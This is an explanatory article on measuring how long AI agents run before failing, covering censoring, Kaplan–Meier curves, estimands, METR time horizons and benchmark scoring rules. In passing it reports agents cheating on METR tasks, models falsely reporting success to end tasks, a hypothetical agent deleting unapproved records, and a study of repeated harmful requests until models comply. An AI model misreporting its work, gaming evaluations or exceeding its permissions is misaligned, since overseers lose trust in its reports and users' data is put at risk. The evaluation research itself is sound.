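# Measuring how long AI agents run before they fail: defining the target when runs end early

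## What does a time-to-failure test of an AI agent measure?

A time-to-failure test measures how long an AI agent works before it first does something wrong. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, calling tools and writing messages. Each action is a step. The statistics come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient dies and engineers use to study the time until a part breaks. Runs often end before the agent has done anything wrong, because the time or money is used up or the agent stops by itself. The tester then doesn't know how long the agent would have worked before failing.

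A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In one example, an agent has to remove duplicate entries from a customer database, and its instructions forbid it to delete a record without asking. It opens the database at step 1, lists the suspected duplicates at step 3, asks about some of them, and deletes those once a person agrees. At step 14 it deletes a record that nobody has approved, so the tester records 14 as the run's time to failure.

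A pass rate would record the same run only as a failure. Suppose two agents each make an unapproved deletion in 3 out of 10 runs, and each run is 20 steps long. When the first agent fails, it does so in the first two steps, while the second never fails before step 15. Both have a pass rate of 70%, but someone with short jobs should pick the second agent, and someone who can watch the first few steps and then leave might well prefer the first.

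The pass rate also depends on how long a task the tester chooses. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, mostly older ones, on a synthetic task in which the agent follows a hidden chain from node to node, one tool call at a time. The open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run on chains of two and four steps, in 87% of runs on chains of eight, and in 13% on chains of sixteen. It would have had a perfect score on a benchmark that stopped at four steps. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same point about manufactured goods by comparing quality at the start of use to a snapshot and reliability to a motion picture.

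### Failure, clock and horizon

Before the first run, the tester has to define failure, the event whose first occurrence the test will time. NIST leaves the definition to the engineer and the customer, and for agents many definitions are possible. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can have one sweet now or two by waiting. At each of 20 steps the agent outputs either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and eating is the failure. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) instead detects a "meltdown", the first step at which the agent's recent tool calls suddenly become disordered. It uses the entropy of the last five calls, which is high when the calls are spread over many tools. An agent that completes the wrong task with orderly tool calls has not melted down, though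 most people would say it had failed.

Only the first failure counts. If an agent makes an error at step 5, corrects it at step 6 and makes another at step 11, its time to failure is 5. A tester who wants to ignore errors that the agent corrects has to exclude them in the definition of failure, because the time to failure doesn't show whether the agent later corrected the error.

A time-to-failure test can measure time in steps, conversation turns, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), minutes or repeated attempts. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts the turns of an adversarial conversation until the model first contradicts itself. A companion to the marshmallow study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), counts "minutes", though these are simulation steps rather than real minutes.

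Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, measures time by how long a human would need for the task. The data come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and record only whether each attempt passed or failed, not when the agent went wrong. The curve combines results from tasks of different lengths, so a point at 60 minutes is the success rate on tasks that would take a human an hour, not the share of runs that had yet to go wrong after an hour.

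The horizon is the point on the clock at which the tester plans to stop watching every run, 20 steps in the marshmallow study. (Mittal uses the same word for the number of steps that a task requires.)

### The survival curve and the hazard

Write T for the step at which a run first fails. The survival curve S(t) is the share of runs still free of failure after step t. The hazard h(t) is the chance of failing at step t among runs that have got that far without failing:

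h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

where the bar means "given that". A run is still free of failure after step t only if it got past every step up to and including t, so the survival curve is a product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Even a hazard of 5% per step causes almost two thirds of runs to fail within twenty steps, because the probability of getting through all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

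The hazard shows when failures happen. In the marshmallow study of 84,540 runs, 82.4% of runs never ate. Another 6.2% ate at the first step, and the remaining failures give an average hazard of about 0.7% for each later step. The hazard at the first step was therefore about nine times the later average, which can't be inferred from the 82.4% alone.

Researchers disagree about how the hazard changes over a run, and part of the dispute is about what they are measuring. In his essay, Ord proposed that the hazard stays constant on METR's tasks. Each agent would then have a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of the two-hour ones. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the data. Its parameter k equals 1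 when the hazard is constant and is below 1 when the hazard falls. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for humans. The half-life rule therefore underestimates an agent's success rate on tasks longer than its 50% mark and overestimates it on shorter ones.

A falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it runs. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, where the older model GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and got all eight attempts right on 25% of tasks. With each attempt as one unit of time, the hazard starts at 39%. If it stayed there, only 2% of tasks would get through eight attempts without a failure. The actual figure was 25%, so the hazard must have dropped steeply, even though the model didn't change between attempts. The hazard fell because the tasks the model handles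 badly left the pool early, and those that remained were increasingly ones it nearly always gets right.

Mittal reports the opposite, that the hazard rises within a run, because the share of correct steps falls from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But this share includes steps after the first error, which the hazard as defined above excludes. Mittal also finds that agents rarely recover from an error, and without recovery the share of correct steps falls over a run even when the hazard is constant. Testing whether the hazard rises would require measuring, at each step, how often runs with no earlier error make their first one.

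### Runs that end without a failure

When a run reaches the horizon without failing, the tester knows only that T is larger than 20. This is right censoring, which the textbook chapter *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* defines as knowing only a lower bound on the failure time. In the marshmallow study, nearly every unfailed run has the same bound, because a valid run ends only when the agent eats or reaches step 20.

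When agents do real tasks, a run can end before the agent fails. In the study by Khanal and colleagues, a run ends when the agent calls a function named "finish" or hits a step limit. If no meltdown has occurred by then, they set its onset to infinity. The log doesn't support that value. If an agent finished at step 12, the log shows only that it went twelve steps without a meltdown, and we don't know what it would have done at step 30.

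The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to draw a survival curve from such data, and it is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose six agents, A to F, work on the database task with a horizon of ten steps and a limit of ten minutes each. A, B, D and E make an unapproved deletion at steps 2, 4, 7 and 9 respectively. F reaches step 10 without one. A slow tool uses most of C's ten minutes, and C quits after step 4 without having made an unapproved deletion. The runs of C and F are censored.

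At each step where at least one run fails, the estimated hazard is the share of at-risk runs that fail. A run is at risk if it is still under observation and has not failed before that step. Multiplying the survival curve's previous value by one minus the estimated hazard gives its new value.

| Step | Runs at risk | Failures | Estimated hazard | S(t) after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
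| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/9 × 1/2 = 0.22 |

Run C still counts among the five runs at risk at step 4. ReliaSoft's *Non-Parametric Life Data Analysis* explains that, by convention, a run that drops out at the same step as a failure is treated as dropping out just after it. At step 7, three runs are at risk, because one has failed and C has dropped out. The curve stays flat between failures.

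Each run initially counts for one sixth of the total. When C leaves, its sixth is split equally among the three runs still going, D, E and F, which then count for two ninths each. The final 0.22 is F's share. This redistribution is fair only if C would have gone on to behave like the other three, an assumption statisticians call non-informative censoring. The assumption fails if an agent gives up because it is already in trouble.

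Six runs are only enough to illustrate the arithmetic. But precision depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. NIST points out that a test with 5 failures among 10 units carries more information than one with 2 failures among 1,000.

### Median and restricted mean

People usually want one number rather than a curve. The median survival time is the first step at which S(t) is 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least half of the runs have failed by then. In the example, that is step 7, where the curve drops from 0.67 to 0.44. If the curve is still above 0.5 at the horizon, as happens with any agent that is reasonably good at its task, the test can't give a median. It shows only that the median, if there is one, lies beyond the horizon.

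The restricted mean survival time avoids the problem. It is the area under the survival curve up to the horizon, and it equals the average number of steps that a run lasts if counting stops there. For the six runs, the curve stands at 1 for two steps, at 0.83 for two, at 0.67 for three, at 0.44 for two and at 0.22 for the last one:

2 × 1 + 2 × 0.833 + 3 × 0.667 + 2 × 0.444 + 1 × 0.222 = 6.78 steps

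The average can't be interpreted without the horizon, which is the maximum number of steps in a run. An average of 6.78 steps is mediocre with a horizon of ten and would be very poor with a horizon of a hundred.

The marshmallow study by Bogdanov and colleagues shows how easily such summaries go wrong. It reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps and a median of about 17. The 17 cannot be the median survival time, because 82.4% of the runs never fail, and the text describes it as the median among the runs that did. But a median of 17 among failed runs doesn't fit the restricted mean either. Over 20 steps, the unfailed runs alone would contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49, slightly more than the reported total. The study numbers its steps from 0 to 19, so the restricted mean may cover only 19 steps. The failed runs would then have lasted 4.6 steps on average, which is impossible if half of them lasted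 at least about 17. The survival curve is safer to rely on than either summary.

### Which question do the numbers answer?

A tester can do this arithmetic correctly and still answer the wrong question. Statisticians who work on clinical trials guard against this by distinguishing three terms, which *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) explains for medical researchers. The estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to learn. The estimator is the method of calculating it. The estimate is the resulting number, which in the paper's example is a difference of −0.7 between two groups of patients.

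The FDA, the US drug regulator, defines the estimand more narrowly in its guidance, as a description of a treatment effect, because trials compare treatments. The term still applies to a test of a single agent, which makes no comparison, because other fields use it for any quantity a study aims to estimate, as Kahan and colleagues note. For the database agent, the estimand might be the probability that it works for ten steps without an unapproved deletion. The estimator was Kaplan–Meier and the estimate was 0.22. Six thousand runs instead of six would make the estimate much more precise, but would not correct a wrong choice of estimand.

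The estimand as just worded is incomplete because it doesn't specify how to treat run C. "How long until it fails?" has no single answer when runs can end early. If the tester wants to know about the agent as deployed, with a ten-minute limit and the option to give up, they count the runs without an unapproved deletion. These are C and F, so the answer is 2/6, or 0.33. If the tester wants to know about the agent with unlimited time, they need to know what C would have done from step 5 onwards. The answer is 0.22 if C resembles the runs that carried on. If giving up counts as failing, C failed at step 4 and only F remains, so the answer is 1/6, or 0.17.

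Clinical trial statisticians face the same choice when a patient stops treatment early, and they have sorted the possible answers into five strategies.

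## What have such tests measured so far?

Three recent studies follow language models until their first failure and draw survival curves from the results. One is the marshmallow study by Bogdanov and colleagues. *Time-To-Inconsistency*, by Li, Krishnan and Padman, tests whether a model keeps a correct answer while a scripted user argues against it. For *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent small models the same harmful request up to ten times and counted the attempts until they complied.

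| Study | Failure | Clock and horizon | Sample | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Time-To-Inconsistency* | First answer that departs from the correct opening answer | Challenges from the user, 8 | 9 models, 700 questions, 36,951 turns | Censored at turn 8 |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Taking the small reward early | Steps, 20 | 8 models, 64 sets of instructions, 84,540 runs | Censored at step 20 |
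| Topol | First reply that a judge model rates as complying | Attempts, 10 | 3 models, 60 requests | Censored at attempt 10 |

### Which runs does the curve average over?

A survival curve averages over the runs the tester includes. *Time-To-Inconsistency* included only conversations in which the model's first answer was right. This makes sense, because a model has to give a correct answer before anyone can talk it out of one. But the nine models get different questions right, so each model's curve is based on a different set of questions.

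This can reverse a ranking. Suppose 300 of the 700 questions are easy and 400 are hard. A weak model initially gets only the easy ones right, and a strong model gets all of them right. Both withstand all eight challenges on 60% of the easy questions, and the strong model also withstands them on 30% of the hard ones. The weak model's curve then ends at 0.60 and the strong model's at (180 + 120)/700, or 0.43, although the strong model does just as well on the questions that both answered correctly. The researchers' regression models account for subject and difficulty, but they use only four bands of difficulty, so they can't remove the problem entirely. The estimand is the chance that a model still gives its correct answer after t scripted challenges, averaged over the questions that model initially answered correctly.

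In the researchers' held-out test data, 88 of 140 conversations failed, on average at turn 5.7, and the other 52 lasted all eight turns. That would put the survival curve at 0.37 after the eighth turn. The size of this test set is odd, because the researchers describe it as a fifth of the conversations. The 36,951 turns must come from more than 4,000 conversations, and a fifth of those would be over 800, whereas 140 is a fifth of the 700 questions.

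The researchers also turned their fitted curves into a warning system. For a conversation that has lasted to turn t, the chance of failing within the next two turns is

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t)

and the system raises an alert when this exceeds a threshold. It gave a warning before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. A simpler rule, based only on how sharply the user's messages change, managed 62% and 32%.

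Other results in the same study are harder to trust. The researchers report that an abrupt change between consecutive prompts raises the hazard, while the total change over a conversation, or accumulated drift, lowers it. But accumulated drift grows with every turn, so longer conversations will tend to have larger totals even if the total has no effect. The researchers reject a statistical artefact as the explanation because a different kind of model gives the same result. That model uses summary figures for each conversation's drift, and if these run up to the last observed turn, they partly reflect how long the conversation lasted. The researchers also contradict the protective effect elsewhere in the study by placing the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift in their high-risk group.

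The forecast scores raise a similar doubt. One fitted model gets a Brier score of 0.000 at turn 8. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so zero means a perfect forecast. Either the inputs reveal how long each conversation lasted, or the scoring counts conversations that survived turn 8 as failures at that turn.

The marshmallow study has no filter, but its sample is an unusual mixture. Bogdanov and colleagues told many of the agents to act as a child, an adult or an older person, and to crave the marshmallow, merely like it or feel neutral about it. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for a "child" as for an "adult". When the researchers removed the role instructions, nearly all runs lasted to the end. Results also differed widely between models. Among the failures that the researchers classified, 15 came from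 GPT-4o-mini and 4,545 from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. If each model had an equal share of the runs (about 10,570), the failure rates were roughly 0.1% and 43%.

The 82.4% of runs that never ate is therefore the success rate of a run drawn at random from this grid of models and roles. It is of little use to someone who plans to use one of the models without asking it to be a hungry child. The handling of odd outputs also affects the rate slightly. The program counts a run as a full wait if the agent announces something like "I won" instead of giving one of the two permitted answers. The researchers also set aside 15 runs as invalid, but with 84,540 runs, those 15 can't change the result.

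Topol's study estimates the share of 60 requests that a model has still not complied with after t attempts. For Phi-3 Mini, the weakest of the three models, the estimate is 57% after five attempts and 48% after ten. So the first five attempts succeeded on 43% of the requests, and the next five on only about 16% of those that remained. Topol calls the early attempts a window of vulnerability and suggests resetting the conversation as a defence.

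Resetting the conversation can help only if the model remembers earlier attempts. Topol presents the attack as single-turn. If each attempt starts from a blank conversation, earlier refusals can't affect the model, and a given request has the same chance of success at every attempt. The hazard then falls only because the requests that work easily drop out early, as happened with the mix of easy and hard tasks in τ-bench, and a reset would do nothing. If the conversation stays open between attempts, earlier attempts might change how the model responds. Topol's steps open a fresh conversation for each request and then repeat, which fits either reading.

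Timing the first failure also magnifies errors by the judge, the language model that labels each reply as complying or not. In a check, its labels differed from human labels in 17.1% of cases. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless replies, then over ten attempts it would record a false failure for 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%, of the requests that the tested model never complied with. Llama 3.2 failed on 10% of requests in total. Nobody knows the actual false alarm rate on these replies, but a small one would be enough to account for much of the result.

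### Medians that the curves can't have

The same study reports a median of 2 attempts for Llama 3.2 and a survival of 0.90 at attempt ten. A Kaplan–Meier median of 2 would mean that at least half of the 60 requests had succeeded by the second attempt, but only six succeeded in total. The reported median seems to be for those six alone. According to Topol's notes to the results, a dash replaces the median when more than half of the requests are censored, but the only dash appears where no request succeeded.

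Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 have the same reported median of 2, which makes them look equally easy to break, although Phi-3 Mini complied with 31 of the 60 requests and Llama 3.2 with six. Phi-3 Mini's curve does fall below one half, somewhere between attempts 6 and 10, so its Kaplan–Meier median lies in that range. Medians among failures can also be based on very few requests. In one category, Topol contrasts a median of 1 for Phi-3 Mini with 7 for Llama 3.2, based on a single request, and 8 for Qwen 3, based on three.

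The marshmallow study's median of 17.0 steps must be an average of many medians. The appendix gives the figure as 16.9785, but steps are whole numbers, so the median of one set of runs has to be a whole number or halfway between two. A median among failures also doesn't fit the study's restricted mean. Elsewhere in the appendix, Bogdanov and colleagues label two versions of the figure, 16.97 and 16.99, as means across cells. A cell is one of 512 combinations of a model and a set of instructions.

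Most likely, the researchers treated every run in which the agent never ate as lasting until the final step, numbered 19, then took the median within each cell and averaged the medians. A cell in which most agents never ate would contribute 19, and a minority of cells in which most agents ate early would pull the average down to about 17. If so, the 17 doesn't conflict with the restricted mean, but the text is wrong to present it as the typical time at which failing agents ate.

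### METR's time horizon and the half-life model

The best-known measurement of how long AI agents can work is based on how long tasks take human experts, rather than how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the human task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given probability. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and fits a curve of the success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

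The time a task takes people measures its difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For tasks that take people a given time, METR estimates the share of its own tasks that the agent completes within METR's limits, after rescoring the runs in which the agent cheated.

In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's set has few tasks left that are hard enough to tell the best models apart. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,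 Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

With the constant hazard per minute of human time that Ord proposed in his Forethought essay, an agent's success rate declines exponentially with the length of the task:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

where H is the half-life, which is the same as the 50% horizon. His rationale was that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing at any one of them fails the whole. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would get through each ten-minute piece with probability 0.5^(1/6), or 0.89, and it would make no difference how finely one divided the hour.

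One known horizon then fixes all the others. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives

t = H × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 × H

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

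Later models fit less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, and *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) summarises a METR report on the best public models of early 2026. The last column below sets k to 0.6 in the Weibull curve that led Ord to withdraw the half-life model, which changes the factor of 0.322 to 0.322^(1/0.6), or about 0.15.

| | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Predicted by a constant hazard | Predicted with k = 0.6 |
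|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 h | about 1.5 h | 3.9 h | 1.8 h |

Part of the gap could come from errors in the human times. If some tasks listed at one hour really take three, the success rate falls more gradually with listed length than with true length, which puts the 50% and 80% horizons further apart. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. These corrections would move the ratio of the two horizons in the table's last row from 0.13 to 0.21, still short of 0.32. But METR couldn't rule out a 60% reduction and a 50% increase, which together would push the ratio well past 0.32. So the two horizons alone don't refute a constant hazard.

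The individual tasks provide better evidence against it. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64. Its 50% success rate therefore comes largely from the difference between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and random failure during a run plays a smaller part than the half-life suggests.

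*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is. In this analysis, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. If the hazard were constant, a 30-minute task would be like fifteen two-minute tasks in a row, so an agent that succeeded on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 0.95^15, or 46%, of 30-minute ones.

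METR's human task times also have a censoring problem, because they are averages over successful attempts only. If a professional gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person longer than six hours, so leaving out such attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than the horizons themselves. The longest tasks often have no human attempts to average. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

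### Traces as Markov chains

METR's data record how a run ended but not the steps that led there. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method that uses the whole trace, the log of what the agent did at each step. The method sorts steps into a few states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often agents move from each state to each of the others. Two more states, success and failure, are absorbing, meaning a run that enters one never leaves it. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

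The simplest version has a single working state. Suppose that at each step an agent has an 8% chance of finishing the task correctly and a 2% chance of failing for good. That leaves a 90% chance of continuing, so after ten steps 35% of runs (0.9^10) are still going. Success is four times as likely as failure at every step, so 52% of runs have succeeded and 13% have failed. The chance of ending is the same at every step, as in Ord's model, but it can vary when there are several working states, because an agent that is retrying may be closer to failure than one that is planning.

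For the general case, let Q be the table of probabilities of moving between working states, r the list of probabilities of going straight from each state to success, and s the starting state. The chance of having succeeded within d steps is

R(d) = s(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1))r

where I is the identity matrix and each term covers the runs that succeed at one particular step. R(d) is the estimand here, and it differs from the survival curve. In the example, R(10) is 0.52, while the share of runs that have not failed by step 10 is 0.87, because it includes the 35% that are still working.

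A run that breaks off before success or failure contributes only the moves seen up to that point, much like a censored run in a Kaplan–Meier estimate. The researchers warn that their estimates of success and failure are too low when many runs break off.

They tested the method on seven sets of 400 artificial traces, about 5% of them censored, fitting the chain to half of each set and comparing it with the other half. The predicted and observed values of R(d) differed by at most 0.053. The researchers had generated these traces from Markov chains, so the test shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one. An agent on its tenth retry may well be in a worse position than one on its first, and the chain treats them alike unless its states distinguish them.

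Another of their experiments shows that matching the timing of successes isn't enough to validate a simple chain. The researchers generated 15 sets of traces in which the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. A test that looked only at the times of success accepted the simple chain in all 15 cases, but the researchers rejected it in every case when they compared it with a model that had the longer memory. Anyone who uses a fitted chain to predict beyond the observed steps is assuming that the next state depends only on the current one, and would need to run both checks on real traces first.

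### Why a common horizon makes censoring easy

In all three studies at the start of this section, the tester chooses the horizon in advance and counts it on the same clock as the failure. Every valid run either fails or reaches that horizon. The Kaplan–Meier estimator then reduces to simple counting. Take Llama 3.2, which complied with six of 60 requests. If a of the requests remain unbroken after the first attempt, b after the second and so on down to 54 after the tenth, the estimate is

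S(10) = a/60 × b/a × … = 54/60 = 0.90

because each number in between cancels. For all three of Topol's models, the survival at attempt ten is exactly one minus the share of requests that succeeded. No run drops out along the way, so nobody has to assume that it would have gone on to behave like the others.

Topol calls the censoring "informative", but in the everyday sense that a model which withstands ten attempts has shown some robustness. In statistics, censoring is informative when the end of observation is itself a clue to when the failure would have come. Under limitations, Topol assumes that the censoring is non-informative in this sense and warns that this could be false if the number of attempts depended on how hard a request was. That isn't the case here, because every request has the same cap of ten attempts.

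A horizon measured on another clock doesn't give the same protection. METR's agents work under limits on tokens and time. If someone counted the steps before each failure, a time limit would stop slow runs after fewer steps than fast ones, and a token limit would do the same to runs with long outputs. If struggling agents work more slowly or write more, the limits would cut short the runs most likely to fail.

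## What ends a run before a failure is seen?

An agent's run can end early because it hits one of the test's limits, the infrastructure breaks, the agent stops, or a person or monitor stops it. For the survival curve, it matters whether the agent could still have failed afterwards. When run C quit in the database example, the agent still had duplicates to deal with and might have made an unapproved deletion later, whereas an agent that has done the job and shut down will never make one. It also matters whether the run's condition helped cause the ending. C had lost most of its time to a slow tool, which may have had nothing to do with how well the agent was working, but an agent that runs out of time because it keeps rereading the same records is probably already working badly.

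### Limits on time, tokens and money

Testers usually set several limits at once. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that assign work to subagents and have to react to the results as they come in. It limited each run to 40 minutes and 100 responses from the main agent, with an emergency limit of five million tokens shared between the main agent and its subagents. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 20 minutes to meet a set of requirements. One of its two agent programs also had a spending limit of 25 cents, but the other had no equivalent, so an expensive run could end early in one program and continue in the other.

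Time limits can end a large share of runs. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 19 agents on their revised version of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. More than half of the failed runs had hit the time limit. The share depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. The weakest agents mostly timed out rather than handing in wrong answers.

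Only some of these timed-out runs would have failed if given more time. When the researchers extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original, few timeouts remained, except among the smallest models. GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 percentage points higher with the Codex harness than with a simpler one, Terminus-2, and the extra time closed most of the gap, so many of its timed-out runs with Terminus-2 were probably just slow. Small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B also solved more tasks with more time, but their scores levelled off at a lower level, so some of their timed-out runs were on tasks they couldn't do.

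In a similar test, Wu and colleagues restarted 41 timed-out runs from the beginning, with a limit of 40 minutes instead of 20, and all 41 finished. Of the 32 they could score, 26 (81%) produced correct code, about the same as the 78% in the main experiment. But these were new attempts, and an agent that got stuck the first time may have taken a better route the second time, so we still don't know how the original runs would have ended.

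Some agents are slow by design. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that keep memories between sessions. Most had five minutes per task, but Agent-Zero had 20 because it delegates work to subagents and often ran past five minutes before completing anything. The model's provider can also be slow. Another agent, Hermes, averaged 71 seconds per task with MiniMax-M2.7 and 258 seconds with Kimi K2.6, a delay the researchers attributed to the provider. With an average that close to the 300-second limit, a busy server could be enough to end a run.

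A limit can even be too tight for a correct solution. In the previous version of Terminal-Bench, the reference solutions to some tasks hit the memory or disk space limits. Buchanan and colleagues raised these limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needs.

### Infrastructure faults

A run can also end because the provider has an outage, a login fails or the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agent works) crashes. The agent still had work to do, so it could still have failed. These faults don't affect all agents equally. In SpecPath, provider faults kept 93 of the 1,470 runs from finishing, despite up to three tries each, and nearly all of these runs used GLM or Kimi models. An agent can also cause a fault itself, for example by running a command that uses up the sandbox's memory.

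Wu and colleagues excluded another 183 runs, 170 because of faulty records and 13 because the program that checks the code broke down. These agents completed their runs but left no usable result. Among the remaining 1,194 runs, the success rate was 78%. It would have been 63% if all the excluded runs had failed and 82% if they had all succeeded. The researchers acknowledge they can't prove the excluded runs were like the others.

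### Four ways to score the same runs

Buchanan and colleagues keep a run in their breakdown of failures only if the agent passed, handed in a wrong answer or timed out. They treat all other runs, about 27% of the total, as infrastructure faults and exclude them. They grade a timed-out run on the state in which the agent left the computer, and 11.8% of these runs pass. Wu and colleagues count every timeout as a failure, even if the code was nearly complete. They retry runs that hit provider faults and exclude those that still don't work. In PAST-Bench, Xue and colleagues give zero to any task that times out or crashes and don't rerun it. Zeng and colleagues rerun those that hit infrastructure faults and grade a run that exhausts its budget like any other.

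Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It finishes 45 correctly and 10 wrongly, 20 time out, and 25 break off because of infrastructure faults. Two of the timed-out runs have left correct work behind. If reruns turn out like the other 75 runs, the four conventions give these success rates:

| Benchmark | Timeout | Infrastructure fault | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Graded on the work left behind | Left out | 47/75 = 63% |
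| SpecPath | Failure | Retried, then left out | 45/75 = 60% |
| PAST-Bench | Zero | Zero | 45/100 = 45% |
| Async-RBench | Graded on the work left behind | Rerun | 47/75 = 63% |

Each of these rules can be defended. Wu and colleagues describe the fixed time limit as part of the estimand. They want to know what an agent achieves in 20 minutes, so a timeout is a valid result. Someone who wants to know what the agent can do at all would choose a different rule. Zeng and colleagues record why each run ended separately from its score. Others can then tell a timeout from a wrong answer, which a score of zero alone would not show, and apply a different rule later.

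Async-RBench's main score measures how an agent reacts to one result from a subagent. An agent that stops before this result arrives gets zero. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the zeros mix agents that mishandled the result with agents that never saw it. Stopping too soon can also ruin the task itself. In one run, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held the second of two sets of plans, and the shutdown cancelled the subagent before it could deliver them.

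### When the agent stops itself

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they have finished, as most test designs assume. The researchers had 20 models act in simulated houses, in 1,000 episodes with limits of 5 to 40 steps. A typical task was to find a lamp and switch it on. The model saw only what a camera at its position would show, and got no feedback on whether an action had worked. To end an episode properly, it had to report the outcome, for example "success", or "off" if the task was to check the lamp. The researchers scored whether the house was in the required state at the end and, separately, whether the model had also reported this correctly.

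Two models reached the goal state about equally often but differed greatly in how often they then reported correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and also ended with a correct report in 37.1%, while InternVL3.5-38B reached it in 39.9% but also ended with a correct report in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting anything, mostly by moving around the house. When models did report correctly, they did so less than two steps after reaching the goal, on average.

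In a time-to-failure test, an agent that doesn't detect that it has finished its task can keep running and still fail. Suppose two database agents have both removed every duplicate by step 12. One stops, and the other continues to step 20. Only the second can still delete a record without approval, so it may fail more often even if both agents are equally likely to fail at each step they run.

Other models stopped too soon. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report, and GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% that way. Among the ten models the researchers studied in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether these models misjudged the situation or used the report to get out of the task. In either case, an agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence that the run was going well.

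The researchers also tried telling the models when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. The share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed and reported correctly rose by 13 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, that share rose by only 0.9 points. Its false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of its episodes that ran out of steps without a report rose by 8.5 points, and its average episode grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8. This small change to the test replaced many of Claude's early endings with later ones of a different kind.

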